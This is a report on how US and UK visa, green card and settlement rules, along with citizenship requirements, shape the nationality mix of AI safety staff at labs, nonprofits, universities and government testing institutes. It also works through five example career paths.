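Small barriers add up when people have to pass several of them. Suppose a foreigner is 80% as likely as a citizen to get through each of three stages: a PhD place, a training programme and a job. Foreigners are then only 51% as likely to get through all three, so a group that starts 60% foreign ends up about 43% foreign. At the training stage, MATS warned some nationalities about long visa waits in 2025. Fellows who need a J-1 visa also can't use its part-time option in the US (MATS's *Frequently asked questions*).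 Someone looking only at a lab's job offers would see neither obstacle.

British residence rules delay people instead of excluding them, so they produce a different pattern. Suppose 60% of the people a vetted team wants have just arrived from abroad, and everyone stays in Britain for five years. With a two-year residence rule, the newcomers can do vetted work for three of those years, so they make up about 47% of the team at any time. A five-year rule would keep them off the team entirely.

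An employer that hires only citizens also raises the share of non-citizens at other employers. If a field has 1,000 people, half of them non-citizens, and a government hires 100 of the citizens, non-citizens make up 56% of the rest. CAISI is too small to change the share at the labs much, but a much larger government testing programme could.

### What this implies for each sector

The rules and the available data suggest the following pattern. None of the figures measures the nationality of a whole sector's safety staff.

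| Employer | Foreigners the rules favour | Closest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Permanent residents, the highly paid and the well published | 15% of GPT-5's contributors had a Chinese degree |
| Nonprofits | Technical staff at groups exempt from the H-1B cap | About half of MATS fellows are international |
| Universities | Students and researchers | About half of AI-related US PhD graduates are non-citizens |
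| US government | None at CAISSI | 0% non-citizens at CAISSI |
| UK government | Technical staff, and Commonwealth and Irish citizens | At most about a quarter of AISI's staff hold visas |

Universities probably have the largest share of non-citizens, because they train foreign students and can file H-1B petitions at any time. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports skilled immigration, cites studies finding that as visa waiting times grow, more foreign graduates in technical fields settle for academic jobs instead of commercial ones.

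Under these rules, a foreign graduate who wants to study a lab's unreleased model may instead spend years at a university studying published ones. Because the university gains the researcher the lab loses, the total number of foreigners in American safety research might not change, and national statistics would not show the effect.

At nonprofits, the mix of nationalities probably differs by profession. If other nonprofits follow METR in sponsoring visas mainly for technical staff, their researchers will be noticeably more international than their finance, events and hiring staff.

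### Do the rules cause the pattern?

A low share of foreigners doesn't prove that a rule keeps them out. Foreigners may not want the job, may never hear about it, or may have a better offer.

CAISSI is the simplest case. Its rule fully explains why it has no non-citizens, but not how many it would have without the rule. Kraus reports that AI companies have paid some leading researchers nine-figure packages, so a foreign researcher with a lab offer might turn CAISSI down even if it accepted non-citizens, as many Americans presumably do. If non-citizens were 40% of able applicants but half of them preferred a lab, they would make up 25% of CAISSI's staff without the rule, assuming citizens kept applying as before.

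The two lab figures suggest that recruitment matters a lot. OpenAI and Meta are both in California and face the same visa rules, so immigration law can't easily explain a gap between 15% and 50%. Some of the gap may reflect different measures, since one figure counts degrees among the many contributors to a model and the other counts origins on a small, hand-picked team. But small teams often grow through personal contacts, and a founder who trained in Beijing will know different people from one who trained in Toronto. The same probably applies to safety teams that recruit former MATS fellows.

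China has tried the opposite policy, but it has evidently had little effect because few foreigners want to work there. The country introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants, yet still has trouble recruiting foreign AI researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). In Carnegie's data, 30 Chinese-educated researchers work in the US for every American-educated one in China.

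The reasons more Chinese researchers now stay in China are less clear. Carnegie names a booming Chinese job market and tighter American visa rules for Chinese graduate students as likely causes. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma likewise describes both deterrents in the US and attractions in China, and mentions pay at companies such as DeepSeek.

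Carnegie's figures show that visa rules can explain only part of the growth in Chinese-educated researchers working in China. These researchers were about 26% of all authors in 2022 (57% of the 46% educated in China) and about 39% in 2025 (69% of 57%). If the share who stayed had remained at 57%, the figure would still have risen to about 32%, because China was educating more of the world's researchers. Changes in where people chose to work therefore account for only about half of the increase, and that half reflects jobs as well as visas.

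The timing also doesn't fit a simple visa explanation well. The restriction Carnegie cites dates from 2020, two years before its earlier data. It could still have had a delayed effect, because a student who failed to get a visa in 2020 might be publishing from Beijing by 2025. The newer H-1B fees and the weighted lottery came too late to affect the 2025 figures much, since authors submitted the papers behind those figures that spring. Nobody yet has comparable data on the effects of the 2026 rules.

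Chinese researchers who were already in the US seem to have mostly stayed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up on 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions when they published at NeurIPS 2019. Six years later, 87 were still in the US, 10 had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. But these researchers had already got past the hardest visa stages, and many had probably become permanent residents, so the result is weak evidence about what a student choosing between Berkeley and Beijing today would do.

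### What researchers say about moving

Surveys offer a more direct way to ask about causes, although the most relevant ones are old. In the GovAI survey of machine learning researchers, which Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues published in 2021, 17% of the people contacted replied. They could choose several factors that would matter in a decision to move:

| Factor | Share who called it important |
|---|---|
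| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate | 66% |
| Personal relations | 60% |
| Ease of immigration or incentives to move | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties in current country | 24% |

Immigration rules may matter more than their last-place ranking suggests, because respondents who have never had trouble with a visa have little reason to choose them. Among respondents in the US who appeared to be non-citizens, about 40% cited current immigration difficulties. The rules can also block a move that every other factor supports. A researcher may care most about the work and still end up in London because no American employer could get them a visa.

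Responses to another question suggest that the American rules matter more. Nearly 70% of respondents in the US considered visa problems a serious obstacle to AI research there, compared with 44% in Britain and 29% in Canada. Zwetsloot and colleagues concluded that the main problem for the US was legal, because researchers wanted to come, while China's was attracting them. The recent Chinese experience fits that conclusion. Zwetsloot's team also allowed that people in other countries may have complained less about visas because employers there needed fewer foreigners.

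CSET surveyed people with AI doctorates from American universities at around the same time. IFP reports that a third of those who had left the US called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision. But leavers were a minority, and in 2017, 87% of graduates from American computer science PhD programmes intended to stay. If the other 13% all left, and a third of them would have stayed under easier rules, the US lost about four graduates in every 100 because of the rules. Actual departures were probably higher than 13%, but other CSET research found that at least 65% of every graduating class of foreign PhDs in technical fields since 2000 had stayed. On the same assumption, the loss would be at most about 12 in 100.

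Neither calculation counts people who never came to the US. Kraus cites a more recent survey of international students about a proposed four-year limit on student stays. Of those who planned to finish a PhD and remain in the US, 18% said they would definitely not have chosen the US under such a rule, and 31% said they probably wouldn't have. People often react less strongly to a rule than they say they would. Kraus also notes that some observers expected a large fall in foreign enrolment in 2025, but early data showed a smaller one.

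Together, the surveys suggest that researchers choose which country they want to work in based on opportunities, and that immigration rules stop some of them from getting there. No one has asked safety staff specifically the same questions. Their answers might differ, because someone who wants to test frontier models before release has only a handful of possible employers and can't easily replace one that is closed to them.

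### Does a citizens-only workforce make governments less expert?

A citizens-only agency may be unable to hire the best people. If 60% of able candidates are non-citizens and ability doesn't depend on nationality, an agency hiring ten people would have to go down to about the 25th-best candidate to find ten citizens.

How much a citizenship requirement matters depends on the specialism. Hundreds of Americans can build a competent coding benchmark, so the 25th candidate may be nearly as good as the tenth. But perhaps only 20 people in the world are skilled in a particular method for detecting deception in models. If eight are citizens and most of those eight already work at labs, the agency may find nobody to hire. It would then have to rely on the labs for expertise about their own models, which weakens the case for an independent tester.

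The best reply is that CAISSI's small budget and lack of vacancies currently limit it more than the citizenship rule does. AISI is larger and more open, but it also has much more funding, so its size is not good evidence for open hiring. Many citizens can also do the work, since about half of AI-related PhD graduates are American.

The reply is convincing for now, but it would weaken if Congress gave CAISI much more money or required tests of every frontier model. The agency would then need many specialists within a few months, and the number of qualified citizens willing to take a government salary would soon matter.

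### Does it reduce trust between countries?

In CSET's study, leading US-based researchers who were foreign-born or foreign-educated were more likely than the others to collaborate internationally (50% compared with 38%) and to work often with people from their probable country of origin. An agency without such researchers may find it harder to explain its tests abroad or to judge what foreign researchers are doing. Other governments may also suspect that an all-American team's tests serve only American interests.

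But researchers can write papers together without their governments trusting each other. CSET found that leading US researchers of every background collaborated most with China, mainly because China produces so much AI research. A Chinese engineer in San Francisco doesn't represent Beijing, and Beijing may distrust someone who chose to leave. Security officials also worry about the foreign contacts that make a researcher useful as a go-between.

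Governments can build confidence in other ways, such as publishing their methods, letting another country's institute repeat a test, or exchanging staff for a limited period. If Kenya wanted to know whether it could rely on an American safety test, having its own experts repeat the test would help more than having a Kenyan on the American team. The nationality of staff probably has a modest effect on trust. Some rules can directly do more damage to trust, as when the June 2026 directive treated citizens of America's closest allies as a risk, regardless of who worked where.

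### Does it affect which risks people study?

People tend to notice problems that they or their families might face. A team of Americans and Britons may test whether a model helps with fraud in English and forget to try Yoruba or Bengali. It may also assume that a country has a working cybersecurity agency or a central bank with modern systems. Researchers from Nigeria or Bangladesh are more likely to question these assumptions early, while the tests are still easy to change.

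Critics of this argument can fairly object that nationality is a poor guide to what someone wants to study. An Indian researcher who took a degree at Stanford, trained at MATS and joined a Berkeley nonprofit may have much the same priorities as an American with that background. Funders, managers and mentors also choose many projects. According to Kraus, roughly 70% of college-educated tech workers in Silicon Valley were born outside the US. If hiring people born abroad were enough to broaden a research agenda, AI companies there should already have some of the broadest agendas in the world.

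A model that deceives its developers or helps someone make a pathogen is as dangerous to people in Dhaka as in Boston. More varied nationalities among safety staff would add little to research on why models deceive, but more to work on misuse, languages and the effects of AI on particular societies, where local knowledge improves the tests.

Visa rules only partly explain why safety teams lack this knowledge. A lab could hire a Yoruba speaker in Lagos on a contract, or pay a Nigerian university to design a test, without sponsoring a visa. Such partners can find faults in a test, but they rarely decide which risks the lab studies next. The people who decide usually work in San Francisco or London, so visa rules still have some influence on whose concerns reach them.

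## How do options change with residence, permanent status and citizenship?

Permanent residents don't need visa sponsorship, and in the US they are also exempt from the export-control limits on visa holders. Citizens are eligible for most of the remaining government jobs. Under current rules, a researcher can go from a British work visa to citizenship in five or six years. In the US, this takes at least seven years for most people and can take decades for those born in India.

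### How a first job affects later ones

A first employer can affect how quickly someone gets through these stages. A researcher who wins the H-1B lottery through a lab can easily move to a nonprofit later, but one who starts at a lottery-exempt employer still has to win the lottery to join a lab. If an employer files a green card petition early, its foreign staff get an earlier place in the queue and usually keep it when they change jobs. Publishing research at a university helps them build the public record they need for the fastest green card route, but confidential work at a lab may not.

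Where a person lives and works also affects their later options. Two years in London count towards British vetting and settlement but not towards an American green card. Some jobs can also limit a person's options long after they have naturalised. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* warns that working for Z.ai, Huawei or SenseTime, which face US trade restrictions, could make an American security clearance harder to get.

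### Three routes to a US green card

| Route | Who files | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1A | The researcher | Evidence of being near the top of the field | Hard for newcomers |
| EB-2 national interest waiver | The researcher | An advanced degree or exceptional ability, and work of national importance | Longer queue than EB-1 |
| Employer petition, EB-2 or EB-3 | The employer | Usually a failed search for a suitable US worker | Slow, and depends on the job |

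The EB-1A works much like the O-1A work visa, except that a candidate without a major prize has to meet three of ten criteria instead of three of eight. Having an O-1A helps but doesn't guarantee approval.

An applicant for a national interest waiver has to show that their planned work has merit and national importance, that they are well placed to do it, and that the US would benefit from waiving the usual job offer requirement. Arguing that AI safety matters isn't enough. A researcher who builds tests for dangerous cyber abilities would have a stronger case with letters from the people who use those tests.

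An ordinary employer petition requires a search for a US worker, which often takes more than a year. The EB-1B category lets universities and companies with established research teams skip this search for outstanding researchers with at least three years' experience. Some researchers file for themselves even when their employer is willing to sponsor them, because they then keep the petition if they lose their job.

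### The queue by country of birth

Congress makes about 140,000 employment-based green cards available each year, including those for family members. People born in any one country can normally get no more than 7% of them. The limit goes by country of birth, not citizenship, so a British citizen born in Mumbai joins the Indian queue. A married applicant can use their spouse's country of birth instead.

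An applicant's priority date is usually the day the government received their petition or the employer's earlier application to the Department of Labor. The State Department publishes cut-off dates every month, and applicants with earlier priority dates can get their green cards. The table uses the November 2026 dates in NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026). The employment dates did not change in December, according to The Korea Daily's *Green Card Bulletin* (2026).

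| Category | Born in India | Born in China | Born in most other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | 1 February 2023 (3 years 10 months) | 1 August 2023 (3 years 4 months) | No queue |
| EB-2 | 1 November 2013 (13 years 1 month) | 1 October 2021 (5 years 2 months) | 1 April 2025 (1 year 8 months) |
| EB-3 | 22 January 2014 (12 years 10 months) | 22 January 2022 (4 years 10 months) | 15 June 2024 (2 years 5 months) |

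The times in brackets are how long people now at the front of the queue have waited. Someone who joins today could wait much longer, because the cut-off dates don't advance steadily. In June 2026 the EB-2 date for India moved back ten months, and in December it was still earlier than in May.

Two rules make the wait easier. An H-1B worker with an approved petition can keep extending the visa beyond the usual six years while they wait. Applicants in the US can sometimes submit their final application before their turn comes, and while it is pending they can get a work permit that isn't tied to one employer. In November, USCIS accepted EB-1 applications from people born in India with priority dates before July 2024, 17 months later than the date in the table.

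Priority dates carry over between these categories. An Indian researcher who gets an EB-2 waiver approved in 2027 and qualifies for the EB-1A in 2030 can join the shorter EB-1 queue and keep the 2027 date. An early EB-2 petition can therefore be useful even though the EB-2 queue barely moves.

### The May 2026 announcement on green cards

On 22 May 2026, USCIS announced in *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Will Grant 'Adjustment of Status' Only in Extraordinary Circumstances* (2026) that temporary visa holders who want a green card must go home to apply, with rare exceptions. This would have been a major change. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Green Card Policy Shuns Decades of Legal Immigration Norms* (2026), H-1B workers and others have for decades been able to apply without leaving the country, a process called adjustment of status.

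The government softened its position within a week. The Department of Homeland Security told the New York Times that the memo was only a reminder of officers' existing discretion, and that each officer could decide whether an applicant had to go abroad. But some lawyers reported that officers had begun asking applicants why they hadn't applied in their own countries, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS issues policy memorandum characterizing adjustment of status as a form of extraordinary discretionary relief* (2026).

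USCIS has not withdrawn the memo. *New Lawsuit Challenges Administration Policies Threatening Green Card Applicants with Family Separation*, from the immigration lawyers' association AILA, says officers must count the decision to apply from inside the US against applicants, who can overcome this only with "unusual or even outstanding" points in their favour. AILA has an interest in stressing the harsh reading because it helped bring a lawsuit against the memo on 5 October. The lawsuit also challenges an August policy that lets officers refuse an application without first asking for missing evidence. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project listed no ruling by mid-November.

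Most researchers can therefore still apply from inside the US, but with less certainty than before. Those who have to go abroad lose the work permit that comes with a pending application, and a slow consulate could keep them away from their job for months. Some might not be able to return at all, because the entry ban still stops citizens of Nigeria and many other countries from getting immigrant visas.

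The separate pause on immigrant visas for 75 countries ended on 21 August following a court order, according to the State Department's *Immigrant Visa Processing Updates for Nationalities at High Risk of U.S. Public Benefits Reliance* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Judge Reinstates Immigrant Visa Processing for 75 Countries* (2026) noted that month that the government could still appeal.

Anyone close to filing needs a lawyer. UCSF's *USCIS Adjustment of Status Memo* (2026) tells the university's students and scholars to speak to their immigration attorney before traveling or doing anything that affects their status.

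### From green card to US citizenship

A green card holder can normally apply for citizenship after five years, or three if they live with a spouse who is a US citizen. They must also have spent at least half of that time in the US. An absence of more than six months can interrupt the period, and an absence of a year or more usually does. A green card holder who takes a two-year job at UK AISI may therefore have to start counting again, and could lose the green card too.

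For someone who faces no green card queue, getting from the first petition to citizenship takes about seven years: a year or more to get the green card, five years of residence and several months for the citizenship application.

### Settlement and citizenship in Britain

Skilled Workers can currently apply for settlement (indefinite leave to remain) after five years, and Global Talent visa holders after three to five, according to IAS, a law firm. Time on a High Potential Individual visa doesn't count towards the Skilled Worker's five years. Long absences, usually defined as more than 180 days in any 12 months, break the period.

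Settled residents can apply for citizenship after one more year, as Chambers' *How to participate in the UK's consultation on immigration routes to settlement* explains. Most applicants also need five years' residence in total, so someone who settles after three years on a Global Talent visa has to wait two more years.

The UK government is about to make settlement harder. On 2 November 2026 it published its final plans for "earned settlement", under which migrants will no longer qualify almost automatically after five years (Home Office's *Home Secretary unveils new rules for migrants settling in the UK* (2026)). It plans to publish the first new rules in December and bring them into force in January 2027, with more changes in 2027 and 2028, according to Right to Remain's *Making sense of the government's earned settlement plans* (2026).

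The original proposal, from November 2025, set a standard period of ten years. Magrath, another law firm, lists three years for high earners and Global Talent visa holders, and 15 years for many low-paid workers. High earners were people with a taxable income of at least £125,140 for three years. An income of £50,270 would have reduced the standard period to five years. Partly because of such reductions, immigration lawyers calculated that the ten-year period would not apply to most applicants (Electronic Immigration Network's *ILPA highlights 20 things you might not know about Home Office's earned settlement proposals*).

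Right to Remain reports that the government has kept most of its proposals but hasn't confirmed every detail. If the government keeps the income thresholds, a lab researcher in London could settle in three years, an AISI engineer on £70,000 in five, and an analyst at a small charity in ten. The choice of employer would then affect how long someone stays on a visa before settling. The Global Talent visa would become more attractive, because its holders could settle quickly on any salary.

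The consultation also proposed applying the new periods to people already in Britain who hadn't yet settled. The chapter on transitional arrangements in the Home Office's *A Fairer Pathway to Settlement* (2026) is relevant to anyone partway through their five years. In correspondence published in its *Routes to Settlement* (2026), Parliament's Home Affairs Committee complained in November that delays had left many people unable to make major life decisions.

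### Losing a job on a visa

| Status | Time to find another job | When the new job can start |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B | Up to 60 days | When the new employer files its petition |
| O-1A | Up to 60 days | After USCIS approves a new petition |
| Student work permission (OPT) | 90 days of unemployment in total, or 150 with the two-year extension | Immediately |
| Skilled Worker | Usually 60 days after the Home Office writes | After the Home Office approves a new application |
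| Global Talent | Until the visa expires | Immediately |

The 60-day periods in the US and Britain start at different times. The H-1B period normally starts on the last day of employment, and it ends sooner if the worker's permission to stay expires. The British period starts after the employer reports the departure to the Home Office and the Home Office writes to the worker to shorten the visa. British contracts also often require one to three months' notice, so a Skilled Worker may have four months or more to find a job.

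Sixty days is very short for a job search in a field with few employers and long hiring processes. A researcher dismissed by METR while on an exempt H-1B has even fewer choices, because most labs would have to enter them in the lottery. It's safest to start looking at the first sign of trouble, and to ask the employer for a later end date instead of a larger lump sum. A person who can't find a job in time can sometimes switch to visitor status and keep looking, but can't work until they change status again.

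Permanent residents keep their status when they lose a job. This makes it easier for them to join a new nonprofit that may run out of money, or to resign from a lab over a safety dispute.

### Five people's options

These cases assume that today's rules stay in place and that each person finds a willing employer. Marriage, previous visas or a criminal record can change any of the answers, so a real applicant should have a lawyer check their plans.

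#### An Indian doctoral student in the US

The student is in the third year of a machine learning PhD and will graduate in 2028. They can do safety research at their university now, and they can do a summer internship at a lab or nonprofit if the university authorises it. The US government's AI testing centre at NIST is closed to them.

In two years, they can use OPT to join almost any lab, research nonprofit or university in the US. A lab can enter them in up to three H-1B lotteries, and METR or a university can file for an H-1B immediately.

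Their options in ten years depend on when they get a green card. Suppose they file an EB-2 waiver petition in 2027. If they later qualify for the EB-1A and the Indian EB-1 queue stays at about four years, they could get a green card in 2031 and become a citizen in 2036, which would make them eligible to work at NIST's testing centre. If they qualify only for EB-2, they would almost certainly still be on a visa in ten years, because the cut-off date would have to advance 14 years in that time to reach them. They could work at a lab throughout.

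Filing a green card petition this early can make it harder to renew a student visa abroad, because students normally have to show that they intend to go home.

London could offer a faster route to settlement and citizenship. If the student moved there on a Skilled Worker visa in 2028, they could settle in 2033 and become British in 2034, but becoming British would mean giving up Indian citizenship. As a Commonwealth citizen, the student can apply for both technical and policy jobs at AISI.

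#### A British engineer

An engineer who has always lived in Britain can apply now to AISI, including for its reserved jobs, and to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI in London. An American lab could enter the engineer in the March 2027 lottery.

If they join a lab's London office, they could transfer to San Francisco on an L-1 within two years. The L-1 doesn't allow a move to another employer, so if they later wanted to join METR, it would need to get them a cap-exempt H-1B. Specialists can keep an L-1 for only five years, so it's worth asking about green card sponsorship before the transfer.

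People born in Britain face no queue for an EB-1 green card and a fairly short one for an EB-2. An engineer who moves in 2028 could have a green card by 2030 and US citizenship around 2035 or 2036, and could then apply to NIST's testing centre while keeping their British passport. But by then they would have spent eight years in California, and the AISI jobs that require the highest vetting would be harder to get than they are today.

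#### A Chinese researcher

This researcher has a Tsinghua degree and works in Beijing. They can already join a Chinese university, Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory or a company such as DeepSeek. Labs in San Francisco and London and universities in Singapore could also hire them if they get a visa. In principle, they could also take technical jobs at AISI that require only the basic check.

In two years, they could be studying deception in unreleased models at an American lab, though probably not testing models for weapons knowledge. If they file an EB-1A petition in 2029 and the Chinese queue stays at its present length, they would get a green card around 2033. That would remove the export restrictions, so they could join the weapons testing team.

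They wouldn't become US citizens until about 2038, so NIST's testing centre would still be closed to them in ten years. They could become British citizens sooner, but they would lose their Chinese citizenship and might still struggle to pass vetting because of family in China. They could still go home, although 80,000 Hours notes that more than six months of study abroad can disqualify people from some Chinese public jobs, such as police work.

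#### An EU policy analyst

An Italian political scientist in Rome can apply now to the EU AI Office, European think tanks and nonprofits that hire remotely. A London think tank can sponsor them for a visa if the salary is high enough. They can't apply for AISI's policy jobs because they have no status under the EU Settlement Scheme.

After two years at the AI Office, they would know how the EU enforces its rules on frontier models. Labs' policy teams and Washington think tanks may value that knowledge. A think tank that qualifies as a research nonprofit could sponsor an H-1B outside the lottery. Any other think tank would have to enter the lottery and perhaps pay the six-figure fee.

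The British reform could change which jobs are open to the analyst in ten years. If they move to London in 2028 on a salary of £48,000, they could become British in 2034 under the current rules and then apply for policy jobs at AISI. If the settlement period becomes ten years, they could not settle until 2038, and could become British only after that. In Brussels they would not have to wait, because their EU citizenship already gives them access to every ordinary job at the AI Office.

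#### A Brazilian with no degree from abroad

A software engineer in Recife with a Brazilian computer science degree can work remotely for a foreign nonprofit, apply for grants or do research at a Brazilian university. Recife is three or four hours behind London, so their working hours can overlap with much of the British working day. Brazil's new AI safety institute may also offer opportunities. They can get Britain's High Potential Individual visa only if their university is on the British government's list.

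They can apply to AISI's technical teams immediately, but would probably do better after publishing some work. Within two years, good remote projects and a MATS fellowship could lead to a technical job at AISI, a London lab or METR. A US lab would have to enter them in the H-1B lottery without the extra chance that an American master's degree gives.

Someone who moved to London in 2028 could be a British citizen by 2034. They would then be eligible for AISI's policy jobs and, subject to vetting, its reserved chemical and biological jobs. In the US, an engineer who joined METR in 2029 and filed an EB-2 petition in 2030 could have a green card by 2032 and citizenship by 2037, just too late to join NIST's testing centre within ten years.

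The American route is also weaker because the 75-country pause on immigrant visas covered Brazil. The engineer might be unable to get a green card in either country if the government won an appeal and USCIS told them to apply from Brazil.

### Working in or about one's own country

In the forum post *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country*, lamparita (January 2026) asked whether someone from Latin America has to move to the US to make a big difference. They do if they want to work inside the US government, and they would eventually need US citizenship. But citizenship rules favour them at home. A Brazilian can join Brazil's civil service, qualify for sensitive posts and advise ministers in Portuguese, while few Americans could do any of these.

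People who have made this choice tend to see it as more than a fallback. Segun, Adams and colleagues, several of whom work in South Africa and Ghana, argue that African views have had little influence on global AI safety debates. They call for an African AI safety institute and for tests in more than 25 African languages. They have an interest in more support for their own region, but they also point to work that teams in California are poorly placed to do. The drawbacks of this choice are fewer vacancies, less money and less access to unreleased models.

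China offers far more jobs. 80,000 Hours recommends technical safety work at leading Chinese companies and universities for people who are an unusually good fit, provided their managers already care about the risks. Otherwise the researcher may only help the company build more powerful AI. Chinese citizenship matters most for work close to the government, including governance research at universities and think tanks, which the state usually backs.

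Foreigners can also work in China, and a visa introduced in October 2025 gives science and technology professionals longer and more flexible stays. But foreign scientists who have worked there describe assimilation as tough, and strong Chinese is close to essential for most jobs.

People can also work on China from elsewhere. 80,000 Hours estimated that, as of 2021, only about 100 people worked full time on AI safety coordination between China and the West. Nationality is rarely a barrier in these jobs, and having a mix of nationalities on a team can be an advantage. But a Chinese citizen at an American think tank may face extra scrutiny, even without access to classified material.

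### Where career advice conflicts

Two 80,000 Hours guides support different choices for a non-citizen. In its guide to US government careers, 80,000 Hours argues that the US will probably be the most important regulator of AI, which favours moving to Washington. In its China guide, it calls work on China one of the most promising options for people with the right background. It bases the China guide on a shallower investigation, and expects the typical person on that path to have little impact, with a small chance of a very large one.

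A think tank is a better start than it may seem for non-citizens who choose Washington. 80,000 Hours generally advises even Americans against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to an influential post takes so long. It also refers non-citizens to a guide written for them by Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a site run by the Horizon Institute.

Advisers disagree more sharply about spending time in China. Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that a long stay, or close contact with Chinese nationals, could make a US clearance harder to get. But the Boren Awards, which fund language study for future federal employees, list China as a preferred destination. Both can be right, since the government needs people who know China but investigates their contacts one by one. 80,000 Hours has also heard that even a visit could rule someone out of some Western government jobs. It is unsure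 how much time in China harms a person's prospects, and suggests that before going, you ask people at organisations where you might later want to work.
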